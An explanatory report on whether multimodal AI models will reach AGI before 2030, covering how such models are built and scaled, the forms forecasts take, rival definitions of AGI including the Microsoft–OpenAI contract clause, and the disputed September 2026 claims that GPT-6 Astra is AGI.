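# Will multimodal models reach AGI before 2030? The forecasts, their evidence and the problem of definition

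## What is being forecast, and the terms needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability. Many people who build or study AI expect it before 2030, and most of them expect it to come from multimodal models, the kind of system that companies already sell. A multimodal model is a single trained model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data (text, images, sound, video, the movements of a robot). A typical statement of the claim is *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an essay by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026. The charity defines AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. It thinks the heads of the AI companies are too optimistic, but it sees a serious argument for AGI by 2030 and puts the chance by 2035 above 50%.

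People disagree about the route as well as the date. METR, in its briefing *AGI*, notes that some expect a few more years of scaling to be enough, while others think that AGI needs fundamentally new approaches. (METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do; scaling means training models with more computing power, more data and more parameters.)

The forecast dates are far apart. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra, released on 3 September 2026, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years, which Tom's Guide put at 2028 or 2029 in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*.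 The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, had a median date of 2050. Its threshold was non-physical work above the level of the top tenth of professionals, at no more than five times the human cost, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). The dates differ partly because the forecasters disagree about the technology, and partly because they are forecasting different events and stating their forecasts in different forms.

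### How a multimodal model works

Developers base their methods for other kinds of data on those for text, so this explanation starts with text. Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that a network can calculate with. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through many layers. Each layer updates each token's vector using information from other tokens' vectors. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for each token that might come next.

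In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, a study from Apple and Sorbonne University, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each colour patch consists of 588 numbers. One layer of multiplication turns those numbers into a vector of the same length as a text token's vector, and the transformer then treats the picture as 256 extra tokens in the sequence.

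Models take in sound and video in much the same way. Developers cut a sound recording into slices lasting a fraction of a second and convert each slice into a vector or a token from a fixed list. They treat video as a series of still frames. Long recordings are hard to handle in practice because they produce so many vectors. At 256 vectors a frame, one minute of video sampled once a second produces 15,360 vectors, about as many as a text of 11,000 words. The models in the Apple and Sorbonne study take images as input but output only text. To also produce images or speech, a model has to output image or sound tokens, which another program converts into pixels or audio.

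Training begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts what comes next in a stretch of data. The training program then adjusts the parameters (the tunable numbers inside the network, usually billions of them) so that the network would have given the right answer a higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of data. Shukor and colleagues drew 45% of their training data from captioned images, 45% from documents that mix text and pictures, and 10% from text alone. Captions help the network learn to connect words with pictures, because the word that follows "a photo of a" is hard to predict without the image patches.

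Reinforcement learning comes next. 80,000 Hours describes the version that taught models to reason. The model gets a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematical puzzle, and writes out a chain of reasoning. If the answer is right, the training program adjusts the parameters to make that kind of reasoning more likely. Developers train tool use the same way, by setting the model a task such as making a purchase online and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. This training works best where a program can check the result quickly. It is much less certain how far the skill carries over to work without clear answers, such as business strategy. The charity judges from the evidence so far that it does "at least a bit".

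Once training ends, developers normally freeze the parameters. A model in use can keep notes and reread them, but it does not learn a job over several months as a new employee would. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis, despite his short timeline, named it in April 2026 as one of the problems still to solve.

### Native models, attached encoders and systems that act

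A *native* multimodal model learns from all its kinds of data from the beginning of training. A common and cheaper method is to take a finished language model and attach a vision encoder, a separate network already trained on images. The encoder converts an image into vectors, which the language model takes as input.

There is only modest evidence that native training works much better than attaching an encoder. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models to compare two native designs, one with a separate encoder and one without. The design without an encoder did slightly better at small sizes, and the gap shrank as the models grew. So a separate encoder has no inherent advantage when everything trains from scratch, but this doesn't establish that native training beats attaching an encoder. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion active parameters, and handled only images and text.

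Operating a computer takes more than describing what is on its screen. In a computer-use system, software sends the model a screenshot, carries out the action the model outputs, such as a click at a certain point, and sends back a new screenshot. A robot needs motor commands instead of clicks, at the speed of the physical world and often with no way to undo a mistake. Errors also accumulate over a long task. A system with a 90% chance of getting each step right completes 20 steps in a row about 12% of the time, compared with about 82% at 99% per step. 80,000 Hours calls perception a major bottleneck for such systems and says that robotics lags behind, though it also reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in 50 hours from visual data alone, around the human level. Robotics matters to a forecast only if its definition of AGI includes physical work.

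### Scaling, computing power and benchmarks

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. For the design without an encoder, Shukor and colleagues estimate it as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 3 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens would take about 7 × 10²¹ calculations.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links these quantities to the model's error, or loss, when it predicts data it has not seen. The usual form is:

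L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model and its data become. With the study's values for native models (α about 0.30, β about 0.34), ten times as many parameters halve the middle term, and ten times as much data cuts the last term by slightly more than half. If developers divide computing power well between model size and data, ten times as much of it lowers the total error by about 11%. That is nearly the same rate as for GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020, so adding images does not seem to make much difference. But L measures prediction error, and nobody has established what value of L would amount to AGI.

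A model's performance also depends on test-time compute, the computing power it uses to answer after training. With more of it, a reasoning model can write out a longer chain of thought, or attempt a problem a hundred times and submit the most frequent answer. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI found that letting its model o1 think up to 100 times longer steadily improved its accuracy on coding problems. A buyer can therefore pay for better answers from the same model, so what a model can do depends partly on how much the buyer spends.

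Researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of science questions that people with a PhD in the field can mostly answer but others cannot, even with half an hour of web searching. GPT-4 did little better than guessing in 2023. In 2024, o1, which OpenAI made by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model, scored 70%, about the same as the PhDs.

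On longer tasks, the score depends on both the model and its harness. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory during a test, feeds back the results of each action and runs this cycle until the task ends. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. Results also depend on the required success rate. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours put it at over 16 hours for the best models at a 50% success rate and about three hours at 80%.

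### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest forecast names a single year. The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee objects that it doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone will score the prediction. A single year also doesn't show whether the forecaster thinks AGI is certain, probable, or just more likely in that year than in any other. Readers misunderstood *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in this way. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later.

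A median date is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A probability by a date is the chance the forecaster gives the event of happening by a chosen date. Newspapers often report a median as if it were a prediction for that year, and readers then conclude that the forecaster rules out anything earlier. The invented forecast below has a median of 2033.

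| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 13% | 23% |
| 2029 | 12% | 35% |
| 2030–2032 | 12% | 47% |
| 2033 | 3% | 50% |
| 2034–2045 | 25% | 75% |
| After 2045, or never | 25% | 100% |

The same forecaster gives AGI a 35% chance before 2030 and regards 2028 as the most likely single year. These estimates are consistent because each of the early years has a relatively high probability, while the rest is spread thinly over decades. 80,000 Hours gives a reason to expect this pattern. It argues that computing power and the research workforce cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030, so progress will probably slow if AGI has not arrived by about then.

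Real forecasts look like this too. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Spreading the added probability evenly between the first two dates implies roughly a one-third chance by 2030, although a headline would give the forecast as 2034.

Other forecasts apply only if a condition is met. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If governments or companies do slow development down, the first forecast can't be scored as right or wrong. Prediction markets similarly have to refund their traders when the condition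 of a bet fails, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions as a nuisance. To compare a conditional forecast with an ordinary one, the reader has to estimate how likely the condition is. For example, if someone gives AGI before 2030 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks the two cases equally likely, their overall forecast is 35%.

Any of these numbers should also be read with the date of the forecast. As recently as August 2026, the most bullish member of Lifland's group gave a 50% chance of the fully automated researcher arriving before 2029. A METR report on the pace of work inside Anthropic did the most to change the group's forecasts, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in it. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s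 No Time*, thinks the group's forecasts moved in the right direction but still puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at under 50%.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Even when a forecast defines AGI and gives a probability, "AGI before 2030" doesn't specify what must have happened by then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. (Language models drafted most of the report's prose, and RAND's researchers checked it.) At the first stage, an AGI system exists, probably inside the company that built it. At the second, widely used products and workflows include it. At the third, it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or the balance of power between states.

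Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the third. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. Outsiders may struggle to tell when the first stage has been reached, since the company holds the system and decides which evidence to release, as with the Anthropic report.

Estimates of how long the gaps last differ. When American factories electrified, productivity across the sector rose only two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must take as long, because software spreads through the internet almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system might help with its own introduction. Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work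 jobs and AI actually doing half of all knowledge work, and a 50% chance that less than ten will. With a ten-year delay, a system that reached the capability in 2029 would not be doing half of all knowledge work until around 2039.

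## Definitions of AGI and how each would be measured

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) came into use without an agreed test. Mark Gubrud, who wrote about the military uses of new technology, used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Few people noticed the term until Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to Ben Goertzel in the early 2000s as the title for a book about machines with broad abilities, as opposed to single-purpose programs such as chess players. The book came out in 2007, and the term remained in use.

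Legg also tried to make the idea measurable. In 2007, he and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up an agent's performance across every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, and gives simpler ones more weight. Nobody can compute this sum, so theorists have used it more than people who test AI systems have.

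Later definitions are easier to apply, but they measure different things, from the work a system can do to its effect on the economy. The choice of definition affects policy as well as forecast dates. Sarma and colleagues report that in war games held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

### Economic definitions

The best-known definition of AGI, from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter doesn't specify a test or who would judge the result. It also sets no limit on cost, so a system that outperformed people at most jobs but cost a million dollars an hour to run would qualify. It is unclear whether physical work counts. Much paid work is physical, but OpenAI's products mostly do desk work, and Fortune (2025) limited the definition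 to "cognitive tasks" when paraphrasing it.

Sarma and colleagues point out that the wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Suppose desk work earns 60% of a country's wages but takes up 45% of its working hours, and manual work makes up the rest. A system that beats people at all desk work but cannot do manual work is AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to hours. A system that beats people at four-fifths of desk work covers 48% of wages and is not AGI by either measure.

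The value of work also changes once machines can do it. If software translates documents for almost nothing, translation earns less and makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work. The work an AI must do to qualify as AGI therefore changes as AI improves, unless the forecaster fixes a base year and counts the tasks people were paid for then.

OpenAI has not kept to one wording. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops both autonomy and economic value. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which restated the company's mission in April 2026, uses the term AGI without defining it. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder. He and his chief scientist preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They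 said they would define what that means when the time came, so outsiders have no better way to check whether the company has met this goal.

### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, a large amount of money depended on how AGI was defined. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived.

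The Charter's wording was too vague for such a contract. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, on documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

The $100 billion profit test doesn't measure generality. A very profitable advertising product could pass it without being able to run a laboratory or learn a trade, and a system that could do any job might fail if competitors sold similar systems at close to cost. Under the reported wording, the system needed only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI would not have had to earn the $100 billion first. But it is hard to see what evidence other than sales would have persuaded Microsoft.

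There was also a conflict of interest. Fortune reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, although OpenAI stood to gain from the decision and Microsoft stood to lose. The two companies changed this in October 2025. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Several things depended on the panel's verdict or on the arrival of AGI:

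- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to hosting the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, lasted until AGI.
- OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft lasted until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on AGI. They ran through 2032 and covered models developed after AGI. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or state the criteria they would apply, so nobody outside the companies could predict what the panel would decide.

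The same agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI independently. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, the models it built were subject to thresholds on training compute. Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence, but Sarma and colleagues consider it a crude substitute because the amount used doesn't determine what a model can do, and companies can design models to stay just below a threshold.

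OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with Microsoft in February 2026 that the contractual definition and process were still unchanged. In April the companies amended the agreement again, so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 under a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence through 2032 would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's (2026) announcement of the changes doesn't mention AGI, and Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) also reported that the companies had scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that Microsoft had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty". Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026)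 reports that the expert panel has also been dropped and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI if it achieves it.

If these reports are right, OpenAI can now claim AGI without affecting its payments to Microsoft and without an outside panel checking the claim. The contract was the one place where two parties with opposed interests had to agree on when AGI had arrived, and they chose to remove that requirement.

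### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes grades in place of a single threshold. It rates a system's performance separately from its breadth. An "emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To count as general, a system has to reach its grade across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

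Under this scheme, the ChatGPT of 2023 was already an emerging AGI. Competent AGI is closer to what most people mean by AGI. The scheme leaves out physical work, sets no cost condition, and rates a system on what it can do, even if nobody has deployed it. Autonomy has a separate scale, from a tool that a person controls to an agent that acts alone. Sarma and colleagues list the scheme among definitions based on the independent pursuit of goals. This is slightly misleading, because a system could be a competent AGI and still work only under supervision.

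The grades make forecasts easier to compare, because two people who disagree about "AGI by 2030" may find that one means competent and the other virtuoso. But Morris and colleagues only called for a collection of realistic tasks that researchers would keep extending, and did not supply a finished set. Until someone decides which tasks to include and what proportion a system must pass, a system at the 99th percentile in mathematics and the 20th in planning a trip has no clear grade.

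Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) treat generality as one of four properties of an AI agent, alongside autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings) and the complexity of its goals. They grade each property separately, so they can describe both a highly autonomous but narrow driverless car and a broad chatbot with little power to act without asking which is closer to AGI. Regulators can use the resulting profile, but it doesn't yield a date for a forecast.

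### Learning new skills

François Chollet objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task with enough training data or hand-written rules. A chess program that has played millions of games is very good at chess, but we can infer little from that about how it would cope with a game it has never seen. Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. By this definition, a system that learns an unfamiliar game in ten rounds is more intelligent than one that needs ten million rounds to learn it equally well.

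Chollet built a test on this idea. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no physical ability or deployment, and little knowledge beyond basics such as counting and recognising shapes. The definition concerns how efficiently a system uses experience, and it sets no spending limit.

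Passing the puzzles would not settle whether a system is AGI, and Chollet has not claimed that it would. They cover a small range of tasks, and his definition does not specify what level of efficiency counts as human. The definition is also open to a practical objection, because a system that had learned nearly every existing job in training could replace most workers even if it were slow to learn a new one. That system would be AGI under OpenAI's Charter but a poor learner under Chollet's definition. The Charter is the better guide to effects on the labour market, while Chollet's definition is more useful for predicting whether a system will cope with problems that nobody has solved before.

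### Higher bars

Some forecasters want a threshold well above the typical worker's ability. Ryan Greenblatt introduced the term "top-human-expert-dominating AI" in 2024, and Kokotajlo and colleagues adopted it for their forecasting model. Sarma and colleagues summarise it as a system that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. Given adequate resources, it could automate almost all remote cognitive work. The definition does not cover physical work.

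The best professionals can be much better than typical ones. A system that writes legal contracts as well as the median lawyer might do most legal work and still do worse than the best specialist on a difficult case. The phrase "virtually all" also means that one persistent weakness could keep a system from meeting the definition. No set of tests exists for this definition, and building one would be expensive because the testers would need leading experts in every field.

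Other definitions cover one kind of work with large consequences. One requires AI to automate all or nearly all of AI research and development, the event in Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027. Another requires systems that carry out scientific research at expert level, from hypothesis to experiment. A system could meet either definition without being able to do an accountant's job. In some sciences, an AI scientist might need robots or human technicians for laboratory work.

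The term *transformative AI* covers any AI system with a large enough effect. Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. A world economy growing at 30% a year instead of 3% would double in under three years instead of about 23. Statisticians could measure that acceleration from national accounts, but only after it had happened.

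The definition of transformative AI requires deployment. Cost matters indirectly, since few people would use a system that cost more than the workers it replaced. No single system has to be general, because many specialised systems could together transform the economy. A general system that its developer never released, meanwhile, might transform nothing. A forecast for transformative AI therefore can't simply be used as a forecast for AGI.

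### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed attempt at a test, takes its standard from psychology and requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The comparison is with one person, so a system doesn't need the combined knowledge of all doctors, lawyers and engineers. The definition leaves out movement, touch and specialised skills that employers pay for, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer the test score as a predictor of automation.

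The definition bases its list of such an adult's abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many mental tests and looking at which results rise and fall together. For instance, people who do well at remembering one kind of list tend to do well at others, which suggests a shared ability behind these tests. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow it.

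Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities to AI, give each 10% of the total score, and divide each into narrower abilities with their own tasks. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2% each. The questions range from what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete to the role of Iran's Guardian Council. A score of 100% counts as AGI. The table gives the published results in points out of ten.

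| Ability | Examples of what a system has to do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer questions on science, history, culture and everyday life | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understand a long passage, write clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule, plan, infer what someone else believes | 0 | 7 |
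| Working memory | Keep track of changing lists, answer questions about a long video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remember a story or a correction from an earlier session | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Produce ideas quickly, recall facts without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot what is wrong in a picture, reason about shapes, generate images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, hold a spoken conversation, keep a beat | 0 | 6 |
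| Speed | Read, write, compare and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | | **27** | **57** |

Researchers call this kind of uneven profile jaggedness, meaning that a system is far better than people at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories. One would expect that zero from a model that lacks continual learning.

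A third of the gain from 27 to 57 came from sight and hearing, which matter for multimodal models and together rose from 0 to 10 points out of 20. Reasoning added seven points and mathematics six. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change. A straight line through the two totals would reach 100% before 2030, but a model could score 100% only if these three abilities started to improve, and the profile shows no sign of that.

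The project page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so the published scores describe models a generation or more behind those that prompted the AGI claims of September 2026. Because the definition is a list of tasks and not an automatic benchmark, anyone can test a newer model, using whichever questions are best at the time. This protects the score from models that have seen the questions in training, but two groups testing the same model with different questions may get different totals.

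A deeper problem with using tests made for people is that they rely on correlations between abilities that may not hold in machines. People who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, so a test of one ability gives information about the rest. This is a large part of why short intelligence tests are useful. GPT-5's profile shows how weak these correlations can be in a machine, so high scores on tested tasks are weaker evidence about untested ones than the same scores would be for a person.

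Equal weights are also a choice. They limit how far a company can raise the score by improving mathematics alone, but nothing shows that hearing matters exactly as much as reasoning. An employer hiring a remote analyst would have a serious problem with a system that forgets every conversation, but none with a system that can't keep a beat.

### How to combine uneven abilities

Adding up points lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the scores, is zero. The choice of average therefore determines whether the system counts as close to AGI.

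Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average is too generous. Reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term storage, so a failure in one ability limits the others. He uses a formula called the generalized mean, which includes both averages as special cases:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, as fractions between 0 and 1, and p sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. With p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. For a system with two abilities, at 90% and 10%, the three results are 50%, 30% and 18%. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

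Fourati doesn't choose one value of p. He calculates the mean at many values between −1 and 1 and takes the average height of the resulting curve. He started from a version of the Hendrycks scores that gave GPT-5 58%, one point more than in the table above. These are the values he reports, in percent:

| Model | p = −1 | p = −0.5 | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | Average over the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
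| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 27 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 50 | 58 | 24 |

The five values for GPT-5 approximately reproduce the result. Joining them with straight lines gives an area underneath of 0.5 × (0/2 + 0 + 16 + 50 + 58/2) = 47.5. Dividing this by 2, the width of the interval from −1 to 1, gives an average height of 23.75, or about 24%. The score falls from 58% because the curve is close to zero over nearly half its width, almost entirely because of the single zero for memory storage.

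A true zero should make the geometric mean zero, but the table has 16% for GPT-5 because Fourati replaces any score below one in a million with one in a million. He does this because the formula breaks down at zero when p is negative. The choice of floor greatly affects the result at p = 0, although he considers it too small to matter. A floor of one in a thousand would multiply GPT-5's geometric mean by the tenth root of 1,000, about 2, and raise it from 16% to roughly 31%. Nobody has measured GPT-5's memory to one part in a million, so the 24% partly reflects an arbitrary setting.

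The measure is also very sensitive to the first improvement in a missing ability. Fourati simulates a future model whose memory storage rises from 0 to 30% with everything else unchanged. The ordinary average rises by only three points, but the five-point calculation, using the ten GPT-5 scores in the Hendrycks table, rises from about 23% to about 54%. By this measure, a modest advance in memory would take a system from about a quarter of the way to AGI to more than halfway. A forecaster who extrapolated the coherence score from GPT-4 and GPT-5 would miss such a jump.

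As support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 solved between 10% and 18% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version of the model, which is closer to his figure of 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because it concerns very few models and there is no reason why a percentage of puzzles solved should equal a percentage of the way to AGI. His argument that abilities depend on each other is stronger than his number. A system that can't retain what it learns is missing something that most jobs require, and an average of 57% or 58% hides that. Publishing all ten scores avoids the problem but leaves no single figure to forecast.

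### Four questions for any definition

A forecast is easier to score when its definition includes a test and a judge. The Hendrycks score comes closest to this, but a system could reach 100% on it without being able to hold down a job. Transformative AI is the definition most clearly connected to people's lives, but nobody could confirm it had arrived until those lives had changed. In the table, "physical ability" means a system must be able to act on the physical world, and "deployment" means people must be using it.

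| Definition | Is there a test? | Who judges? | Is physical ability required? | Is deployment required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | No | Nobody named | Unclear | No |
| Microsoft–OpenAI contract, 2023 terms | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI | No | Not formally, but hard to show without sales |
| Microsoft–OpenAI contract, October 2025 terms | Criteria not public | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | Not public | Not public |
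| Levels of AGI, "competent" or above | Percentile thresholds, but no finished set of tasks | Nobody named | No | No |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | ARC-AGI puzzles, as a partial test | Whoever runs the puzzles | No | No |
| Score of Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, tasks for ten abilities | Anyone who runs the tasks | No | No |
| Coherence score of Fourati | Same tasks, stricter average | Anyone who runs the tasks | No | No |
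| Better than top experts at cognitive work | No agreed set of tasks | Nobody named | No | No |
| Transformative AI | Growth or automation statistics, after the event | Nobody named; economists could check | Not by definition | Yes |

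## The claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived, judged by rival definitions

In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, both said that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Neither defined AGI, so critics had no definite claim to refute and forecasters couldn't tell whether their predictions had come true.

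### What Huang and Brockman said

Huang has used at least two definitions. In 2023 he described AGI as software that could pass tests approximating normal human intelligence reasonably well, and he expected it within five years, according to HotNews' *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”*. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him another, an AI that could start a technology company and build it into one worth $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered. He added that Fridman hadn't required the company to keep its value. R&D World reported that he had in mind something like an app that is briefly popular and then "kind of dies away". In the same interview he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that few researchers accept Fridman's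 definition, which is narrower than most.

Huang's 2023 forecast runs until 2028, but it is already hard to score. He mentioned tests without saying which ones, and in 2026 he announced success by a standard unrelated to them.

Brockman was more cautious at first, calling himself "70 to 80% there" in the spring of 2026 on whether AGI had arrived. He expected it within a couple of years, in a form that would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. At Astra's launch on 3 September he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI did not formally claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's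 GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes.

Three days later Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He also used the post to advertise Nvidia's hardware, mentioning that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of its Grace Blackwell processors and that 400,000 more were coming, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Shortly before, he had called the term AGI effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*. His commercial interest is a good reason to want someone else to check the claim, though it doesn't make the claim false.

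Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes Brockman, who shared the post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". It is hard to imagine a test result that could disprove such a loose claim.

### What the critics objected to

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, answered Huang within hours. He complained that Huang had given no evidence or definition, and called the post an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He argued that Astra still did not meet conventional definitions of AGI.

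Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, though he gave no example. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches people at everything, but it would not rule out AGI under OpenAI's Charter, which requires only that a system outperform people at *most* economically valuable work. Brockman himself had said that AGI would be uneven, so he and Walsh could agree on what Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

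Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejected the claim, arguing that no definition is stable enough to measure Astra against. She asked what "smarter than humans" could mean when nobody has said which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. Her argument also weakens confident denials, because without a stable definition nobody can show that Astra falls short.

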